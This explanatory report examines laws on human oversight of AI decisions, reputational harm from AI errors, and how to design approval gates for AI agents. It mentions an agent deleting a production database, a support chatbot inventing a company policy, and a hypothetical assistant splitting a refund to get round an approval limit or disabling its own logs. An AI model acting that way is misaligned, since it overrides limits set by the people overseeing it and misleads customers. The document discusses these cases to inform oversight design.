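| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision | Applies since 5 February 2026; detailed guidance is still a draft |
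| California's privacy regulations | Automated decisions on lending, housing, education, work and health care | Companies already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Automated tools that influence similar decisions | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | AI agents of any kind | Voluntary guidance since January 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

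The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the act's term for the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

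- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

This is one of the few statutes that name a psychological bias, but it requires little of the provider. The provider has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system, and a paragraph in the manual might be enough. Like a chatbot's disclaimer, such a general warning may change nothing. A stricter reading would start from the word "effectively". If tests showed that reviewers almost never noticed a system's errors, the provider could hardly call the oversight effective just because the manual mentioned the problem. The article does not apply yet, so no court has chosen between these readings.

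The power to stop a system is also limited by how fast the system acts. A person can halt a system that takes an afternoon to work through a list of applicants, but the agent at PocketOS erased the database in nine seconds.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person caught half of the false matches and their errors were independent, together they would catch 75%. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if two checks are considered disproportionate.

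The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people affected by Annex III decisions that such a system played a part. A deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

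None of these duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for deployers. The legislators said that delays with technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

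Even then, the rules will generally apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

One relevant duty, the AI literacy requirement in Article 4, applies now, though the same amendments weakened it. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop it. A training course for reviewers would probably satisfy the new requirement, even if it didn't make them better at finding errors.

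Companies that prepare early can use some official guidance, such as a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with requirements such as effective oversight. An inspector can quickly check whether a stop button exists, but would have to watch what reviewers do when the system is wrong to find out whether they remain alert to automation bias.

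### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

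The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave open, in which a company puts a human into the process by having an employee click "approve". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

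The court rejected this division of roles. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that companies could get around Article 22 if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. The applicant also could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally would not know how the score worked. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody has objected.

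Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. A company therefore cannot settle the matter by labelling the output "for information only". It has to know how its staff or customers use the output.

The court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, and how often people follow the score is an imperfect guide. If a system recommends refusing 100 applicants and is right about 97 of them, a reviewer who catches every error would still follow it 97 times, while one who reads nothing would follow it 100 times. The SCHUFA case also involved two companies, and the score was complete before any human saw it. When one company both runs the system and reviews its output, the quality of the review probably matters more, because the dispute would be over whether the decision was "solely" automated.

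Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force while the EU revises the regulation. The European Commission proposed changes to the article in November 2025, but an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

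### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

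The act also relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A lender may now refuse ordinary credit applications automatically if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

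The act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can do so by regulation. For the intelligence services, the same act uses a weaker test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A clerk who could have clicked "reject" but never looked would be enough human involvement under that test, but not under the one for ordinary companies, which requires the involvement to be meaningful.

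Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the ordinary test for human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The involvement must be active and more than "a token gesture". It must come before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. Checking a sample isn't enough, because the decisions outside the sample receive no human involvement. The ICO's example of real involvement is an HR manager who reviews the records of a clocking-in system before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

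Under this guidance, a system makes no decision of its own if it only applies a rule that a person set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The €50 refund cap would therefore need no reviewer. But a system that used a customer's history to judge whether she was likely to be dishonest would be evaluating her.

*AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, lists the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

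The ICO has also begun to look at how companies use AI agents. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the regulator sought evidence on this until 20 November. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, warned that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) describes the ICO's message as a strong warning that companies remain responsible for personal data when AI acts autonomously.

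### The United States

No general federal law requires private companies to have a person review AI decisions, so state law and the rules for particular industries matter more.

The most detailed definition of human involvement is in regulations that California's privacy agency completed in September 2025. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. The rules do not cover a tool if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

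If the reviewer does not meet the requirements, the company must notify people before using the tool, tell them how it reached its result and generally let them opt out. Often, the company need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. It can therefore choose between properly reviewing every case and properly reviewing only those that people contest.

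Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law centres on notice and explanation. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the case.

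The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has no specific rule on human oversight but can act against unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These are investigations of developers, and the FTC has not announced any violations. It could use the same power against companies that deploy AI. For example, a company that promises customers that "a person reviews every decision" could face a deception claim if its staff approve everything without reading it.

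Financial regulators keep a closer watch on firms that use AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokerage firms under federal supervision, covered AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that an agent may act without human approval or beyond what its user intended. It suggested that firms consider where a person should be in the loop and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's rules already require firms to supervise their business, whatever technology they use.

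### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is based on the actions an agent can take, so it covers deleting a database as well as refusing a loan.

The framework has four parts. Organisations should assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help end users to use agents responsibly. Limiting the risks includes choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and data. Organisations should then define when an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as large payments or deletions. The framework also warns of automation bias, and recommends training reviewers and regularly auditing whether their oversight works.

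This advice suits agents better than Article 22, which applies only when there is a significant decision about a person. But the advice is not binding, so an organisation that ignores it faces no penalty unless it also breaks a law.

### What makes a reviewer's role real

The European, British and Californian texts agree on much of what a reviewer needs.

| The reviewer needs | EU AI Act | ICO's draft guidance | California's definition |
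|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "Necessary" authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Competence | Necessary competence and training | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
| Time | No figure; arguably part of "necessary support" | No figure, but a review of every decision before it takes effect | No figure, but enough to analyse the output |
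| Information | Means of interpreting the output | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Record | System logs for at least six months | A record of how the person took part | Not part of the definition |

Practitioners quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also name literacy, training and authority. Review time is the weak point, because none of these texts sets a minimum. It also costs a company the most, since training happens once but the company pays for review time on every case.

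If a clerk at a lender approves 300 recommendations on credit applications in a seven-hour day without breaks, she has 84 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 300 applications need 50 hours, or more than seven clerks. Even at two minutes each, they would take ten hours. A regulator could conclude from these numbers alone that she does not review every application.

More time would not be enough if she lacked something else on the list. She may have the authority to reject a recommendation but be less likely to use it because each rejection needs a supervisor's signature, while an approval takes one click. She may know how to operate the software but not that it handles self-employed applicants badly, or she may see a score and a summary but not the payslips. In either of these last two cases, she could spend ten minutes on a file and still have no basis for disagreeing.

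The lender's records may contain only her name and the times of her 300 decisions each day. A useful record would also show what she saw, which documents she opened, what she changed and why. If the lender knows roughly how often the system is wrong, it can also compare that rate with how often she overrides it. With an error rate of 3%, she would see about 180 wrong recommendations in 20 working days. If she overrode none of them, the lender would find it hard to argue that she had reviewed them.

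The legal consequences depend on where the lender is. In the EU, its refusals would probably count as solely automated and be unlawful unless an exception applied. From December 2027, it could also breach its duty under the AI Act to give the clerk adequate support. In Britain, refusals based on ordinary data would be lawful, but the lender would have to give applicants the four safeguards. It has probably not done so if it believed the clerk's click made them unnecessary. In California, from January 2027, it would have to give applicants notice, information and either an opt-out or an appeal.

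In Britain and California, the lender might do better to admit that its decisions are automated. If 100 of the 300 applicants are refused and 15 of them object, the clerk who now spends seven hours on all 300 files could instead spend 28 minutes on each objection. This approach misses people who were wrongly refused but did not object, and they may be the least able to argue their case. It works only if objecting is easy and the lender separately checks the system's overall accuracy.

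### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green doubts that better drafting can make these duties work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of people with the experimental evidence. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide this oversight. They defer to wrong advice and, when they do override a system, often make the outcome worse. Oversight rules also do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable, since an agency can answer every criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

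This second step depends on how an organisation behaves once it has a reviewer. Let *p*₀ be the highest error rate it would tolerate without one, *p*₁ the error rate of the system it adopts because it has one, and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. People are better off with the reviewer only if

*p*₁ × (1 − *c*) < *p*₀.

An agency might accept a 2% error rate from an unreviewed system, but accept 5% if clerks check the output. The clerks would then have to catch more than 60% of the errors to do better than the 2% system. The puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's study caught only 42% at their best. That figure can't be applied directly to benefit claims, but it suggests that 60% is a demanding standard. If the agency would have used the 5% system even without review, every error the clerks catch is a gain, provided they do not overturn too many correct decisions. Green's objection is therefore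 strongest when an agency approves a doubtful system because of a promise of human review.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined what happens to the reviewer after a failure. She compared the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of her main cases was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots used to automated flight suddenly had to take over with confusing information. Much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes.

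A later case is more ambiguous. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but federal accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that can be expected when someone watches a car that nearly always drives well. The credit clerk is in a similar position, since her employer chose the system and the pace of work but her name is on the approval.

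The laws above partly address Elish's concern because they impose duties on companies. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act bind the provider and the deployer, and a clerk's lack of time or training is evidence of the deployer's breach. However, they do not prevent the lender from dismissing the clerk. Professionals who sign in their own name, such as lawyers, also remain personally responsible, which is fair when they had the means to check. For example, Peter LoDuca could have looked up the cases in the *Mata* brief.

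The SCHUFA ruling is a good reply to part of Green's argument. The court examined how banks used the score and gave no weight to the formal presence of a human decision-maker at the bank. If it is enforced, such a test makes it harder to legitimise a system by adding a token reviewer.

Human review can also let people contest decisions. An applicant who was refused may explain that the unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name, which gives the reviewer information the system lacked and a specific point to check. Poor results from people checking routine output are therefore weak evidence of how well they handle appeals.

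Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works, and the public would be able to review and reject its case. None of the binding laws described here requires such evidence from a private deployer. The AI Act could come closest if the technical standards still being prepared define "effectively" by what reviewers catch in tests.

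## How AI failures damage an organisation's reputation

No binding law requires a private company to prove that its reviewers catch errors, but customers can leave when they learn of an error the reviewers missed. Reputational damage usually develops in steps. Somebody notices the error, people decide whose fault it was, and the organisation responds. Customers, clients or investors may then change their behaviour. Bad publicity does the organisation little harm unless some of them do.

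Refunds, fines and repairs are direct costs. Reputational loss is the future profit an organisation loses because people no longer want to deal with it. Suppose the shop's AI assistant wrongly refuses ten refunds of €180. Paying them late costs €1,800. If 40 people who read about it stop shopping there, and each would have brought in €50 of profit over the coming years, the reputational loss is another €2,000. This loss can far exceed the cost of the original mistake because it depends on how many people hear about the error and care about it.

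How much people blame an organisation for a failure affects whether they stop dealing with it. W. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, a standard framework in public relations research, predicts mild blame for technical faults, which look like accidents, and stronger blame for human errors, which look preventable. When an AI system invents a source and an employee sends it to a client unchecked, people can see the invention as a technical fault or the failure to check as a human error. Coombs also expects people to blame an organisation more if it has had similar crises before.

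### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review an IT system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, told journalists that the report contained false references, according to Fortune (2025).

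On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors in Deloitte's report. The list appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. Deloitte had cited two books it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

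Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte had trained the whole team to check AI output against the sources. The staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. They probably thought formatting footnotes was too clerical to need a careful check.

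In October the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). Her admission is hard to reconcile with the September letter, in which Deloitte described the review as in line with its training and policies. But in both accounts, the failure was in the checking. A Labor senator took the same view, accusing the firm of having a "human intelligence problem" (*Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*).

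Deloitte's response created a second dispute. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had not told it about using AI for the citations. Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected that nobody had mentioned generative AI as the cause and asked Deloitte to correct its statement. She also demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, citing the defects and the failure to disclose. Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of the fee, and issued a corrected report, but maintained that the findings were unaffected.

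Deloitte faced consequences beyond the refund. In December, *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (Australian Financial Review, 2025) reported that the partner responsible was leaving. The employment department's secretary, Natalie James, said she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. The Department of Finance had written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the firm's work. It was also reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers, according to *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

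It is much less clear how much business Deloitte lost. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) lists at least four large Deloitte contracts that were active in the second half of 2025, worth about A$26.8 million in total. But some of these contracts run for years, so agencies that had lost confidence in Deloitte might not yet have been able to switch firms. The list also records no breaches of the supplier code of conduct, but it covers only contracts of A$2 million or more, so it would not show a breach on the A$440,000 contract.

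Losing even one contract could cost Deloitte more than the refund. Its largest Defence contract on the list is worth about A$7.5 million. At a 15% profit margin, missing out on a contract of that size because of the scandal would cost the firm about A$1.1 million, more than eleven times what it repaid. The margin is an assumption, and outsiders cannot easily identify the contracts the firm would have won without the scandal.

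Deloitte soon faced similar complaints elsewhere. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, November 2025) described suspected fake studies, attributed to real researchers, in a healthcare report for a Canadian province. In October 2026 Reddit users found invented references in a A$166,000 Deloitte study on merging three universities in Western Australia. This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used generative AI. The firm called the errors minor, and the state government told it to correct them (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026).

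Guardian Australia then found mistakes in the sums. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that two costs totalling A$659 million appeared as A$399 million, and that the government asked for its money back. On 25 November, *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (Cedar News, 2026) reported, without details, that the state had suspended Deloitte from government work. If that is right, the second Australian case brought a heavier penalty, as Coombs's theory would predict. But a A$260 million error is also more serious than a false footnote, so Deloitte's history may not explain the heavier penalty. The arithmetic errors may have had nothing to do with AI, though the fake references gave people a reason to look for them.

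### Cursor's invented login policy

Cursor, the coding assistant later involved in the PocketOS deletion, had a customer support failure in April 2025. Users found that switching between devices logged them out. One emailed support, and an AI chatbot called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription, as a security feature. Cursor had no such rule, and nobody had checked the chatbot's answer before the customer received it.

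The user posted about the reply on Reddit, where others took it as an official policy change. Many programmers work on several machines, and some said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, replied about three hours later that there was no such policy and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" (eWeek). He later explained that a security update had caused the logouts. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* reports that the company also offered refunds to affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies.

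The first people to cancel were reacting to the supposed policy, since they did not yet know that an AI had invented it. Truell's correction removed that reason for leaving, but according to Fortune, some customers then objected to the lack of transparency. The bot had used a human name, and Cursor had let it state policy without human review. Calling the reply a bot's mistake explained the error but did not excuse Cursor for failing to check it.

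CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* describes a "wave" of cancellations, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says only that the error reportedly led to some. Neither gives a number, and people who announce on Reddit that they are leaving may stay or come back. An estimate of the lost revenue would need to include how many subscribers left, how long they would otherwise have stayed, and how many returned. For example, if a hypothetical 500 subscribers, each paying $20 a month, had left a year earlier than they otherwise would, Cursor would have lost $120,000.

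The company kept growing despite whatever loss the incident caused. Nolan (2025) reports in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* that by December 2025 the company was a $29 billion start-up whose employees got most of their IT support from AI. The incident may still have done harm, because fast growth can hide lost customers, but this growth suggests that a quick correction and a popular product can limit the damage from a single wrong answer.

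### Whether people blame the algorithm or the company

Experiments can separate the effect of an AI error from other events at a company, but their results are mixed. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran eight experiments comparing reactions to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm or by a person. People responded less negatively to the brand when an algorithm made the error, because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind than a person and therefore as less responsible for the harm.

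This advantage may not extend to modern chatbots. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found harsher reactions when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, interacted with customers or did a subjective task. Cursor's bot met at least three of these conditions. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic and colleagues, 2022) combined data from a telecom company's chatbot with experiments. It found that a humanlike chatbot lowered angry customers' opinion of the company, but found no such effect among other customers. People who contact support because they cannot stay logged in are likely to be annoyed already.

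In two experiments in *Who Gets the Blame for Service Failures?* (Leo and Huh, 2020), people held a robot less responsible for bad service than a human employee, but held the company more responsible when the robot had provided it. Both papers found that people hold a machine less responsible, but they differ on whether the company benefits.

The findings may differ because the studies measured different things. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured people's overall response to the brand, while Leo and Huh asked how much responsibility the company bore. A customer may hold a company fully responsible for a software error and still judge it less harshly than if a careless employee had made the error. What people expect the company to check probably matters too. Deloitte's client was paying for independent assurance, so it had little reason to excuse an unchecked reference just because software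 had produced it.

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that, after an algorithm made an error, people reacted less negatively if the company said that technology supervised the algorithm than if it said that humans did. Mentioning a human supervisor may remind people that somebody could have prevented the error. Human review is still worth keeping where it catches mistakes, because an error that never reaches a customer does not damage the company's reputation. But a company that advertises human review may face more blame when the review fails.

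AI failures can also damage organisations that had no part in them. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 people on AI in government services. Typically, participants learned that an AI system or an official had made a mistake, for instance over a disability benefit, and judged how likely another system or official was to fail. They generalised more between AI systems than between officials because they thought AI systems were more alike.

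That assumption can be reasonable when two agencies use the same underlying model, because a flaw in one system is then evidence about the other. It is less reasonable when the failure came from poor checking, which varies between organisations even if they use the same software. The results from Longoni and colleagues suggest that a company with careful reviewers could lose some trust because of a careless competitor. However, the study measured expectations, so it does not show how many people would stop using a second service.

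*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) helps explain why disclosure became a separate dispute for Deloitte. In its 13 experiments, people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI for their work, and trust fell further if a third party exposed the use than if the person admitted it. A consultant who expects nobody to find out therefore has a reason to keep quiet, but loses more trust if somebody does. The experiments tested reactions to AI use rather than to errors, so they cannot show how much of the anger at Deloitte came from the false references and how much from its silence about using AI.

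Participants in most of these experiments are also told who or what made the mistake and asked to react immediately. In practice, the cause may emerge weeks later, and people also judge the company on its explanation. A government department also cannot cancel a large contract as easily as a participant can lower a rating.

### What companies tell investors

Large companies evidently consider AI a threat to their reputations. In October 2025 the Conference Board, a business research group, examined the annual filings of S&P 500 companies. *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* found that 72% disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Reputational risk was the most common type, disclosed by 38% of companies, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%.

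These figures measure only worry about AI, and they measure it imperfectly. US rules require listed companies to describe the material factors that make their shares risky, including events that have not happened. Adding a sentence about AI takes almost no effort, and leaving it out could help a shareholder who later sues. Lawyers also read competitors' filings, so similar wording can spread without any new incidents.

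A count also gives a bank that mentions a possible chatbot error in one sentence the same weight as a software company whose whole business depends on AI. Neither has to state how likely a failure is or how many customers it would lose. The rise from 12% to 72% therefore does not mean that AI failures became six times as common or as expensive. The filings would measure loss only if they reported cancelled contracts, lost customers or lower revenue after a particular incident.

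### Share prices after an AI error

Share prices come closer to measuring loss, because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn. Researchers usually compare a share's return with the return they would have expected without the incident. In the simplest version of this method, called an event study,

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ),

where *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ the market's return, *α* the share's usual return when the market is flat, and *β* how strongly it usually moves with the market. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's earlier market value gives the loss in money. Subtracting expected fines, compensation and repair costs leaves an estimate of the reputational loss.

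The best-known AI example is Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system in an advertisement Google published in February 2023. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7.7% on 8 February, when Reuters reported the mistake, reducing the company's market value by roughly $100 billion. The Nasdaq index fell by about 1.7% that day. With *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, the abnormal return was about −6%, a loss of roughly $80 billion.

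Fines and repairs would explain almost none of that, but it would be wrong to treat it all as reputational loss. Microsoft had announced an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before, and Google's own presentation on 8 February disappointed some investors. They may have worried less about one false answer than about Google's ability to defend its search business. An event study cannot separate causes that occur within a day of each other. The Alphabet case is also a limited guide for ordinary deployers, since few have to convince investors that they can build a leading AI model.

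Neither Deloitte nor Anysphere had publicly traded shares when its errors came to light, so this method could not measure their losses. Even for a listed company, a single bad refund or report usually affects the share price too little to be distinguished from normal daily movements.

Research on other corporate failures gives a better idea of who is likely to react. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied companies penalised by Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange. On average, the reputational loss was almost nine times the financial penalty, but it appeared only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not outsiders. Because these were regulatory offences, the multiple may not apply to AI mistakes. The difference between customers and outsiders seems more likely to apply, because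 customers, unlike outsiders, can take their business elsewhere. If so, a company could lose more business over a chatbot that misleads its customers than over an agent that does greater damage to somebody else's system.

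## Deciding which actions need approval, and building the gate

Nobody can carefully review everything an agent does, and if a company requires it, reviewers will approve most actions without reading them. The company therefore has to choose which actions should go through an approval gate, which blocks an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. It then has to build the gate so that the agent cannot bypass it.

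### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

Official advice tends to list types of action that need approval. Google's Android developer guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* calls for explicit approval before an AI model deletes data, makes a purchase, sends a message or changes a critical setting. That list is a sensible start, but the type of action is too coarse a test on its own, because deleting a draft that can be restored for 30 days does little harm, while deleting the only copy of a customer database can ruin a company.

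Five features separate such cases:

- **Reversibility:** whether the organisation can undo the action itself, and in time.
- **Size of loss:** the most that one action can cost, and the total if the agent repeats it.
- **Effect on outsiders:** whether the action reaches customers, suppliers or the public.
- **Sensitivity of data:** whether it exposes health, financial, login or private information.
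- **Clarity of the request:** whether the user asked for this action or the agent inferred it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) derives a similar scheme from 538 tools that agents can use. The scheme records what each tool does, how sensitive its data is, and whether its effects reach other people, money or the physical world. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from coding agents. They found that people also consider whether an action fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running.

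The table applies the five features to the refund assistant and to an office agent with access to mail and files.

| Action | What decides it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order a customer is asking about | Changes nothing and shows only her own data | Run |
| Search the published returns policy | Changes nothing and the data is public | Run |
| Refund up to €50, within policy, to the original card | Small loss, clear rule | Run and log |
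| Move old mail to an archive folder | Easy to reverse | Run and log |
| Refund €180 on a coat bought 45 days ago | Larger loss, outside the usual rule | Ask |
| Send a message to someone outside the company | Nobody can recall it | Ask |
| Delete files after a request to "clean up" | Hard to reverse, and the request is vague | Ask |
| Pay into a bank account named in an incoming message | Large loss, and an attacker may have written the message | Never |
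| Delete a production database or its backups | Possibly ruinous and irreversible | Never |
| Change its own permissions or switch off the log | Removes the other safeguards | Never |

"Run and log" means that somebody will review the record later or that an automated alert monitors it. "Never" applies only to the agent, so a person can still delete a database through another system with her own login.

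Limits must also cover totals. An assistant that needs approval above €50 could pay the €180 as four refunds of €45, perhaps to complete the task after a refusal. The payment system should therefore add up refunds by order and by customer. Similarly, reading a confidential file and sending a routine message may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file. A gate that records what the agent has read can hold the message for approval.

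### When asking costs more than it saves

The hardest choice is usually between "run and log" and "ask". To make it, a manager can compare an action's average cost with and without a gate. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *L* the loss if it runs, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of one review. (Earlier formulas used *c* for the catch rate.) Let *f* be the share of good actions that reviewers wrongly refuse and *r* the cost of each wrong refusal, such as an annoyed customer and a second look at her case.

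Without a gate, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With one, the organisation pays *c* for the review, loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and loses (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r* on good actions that she refuses. Asking pays when this second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*.

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs.

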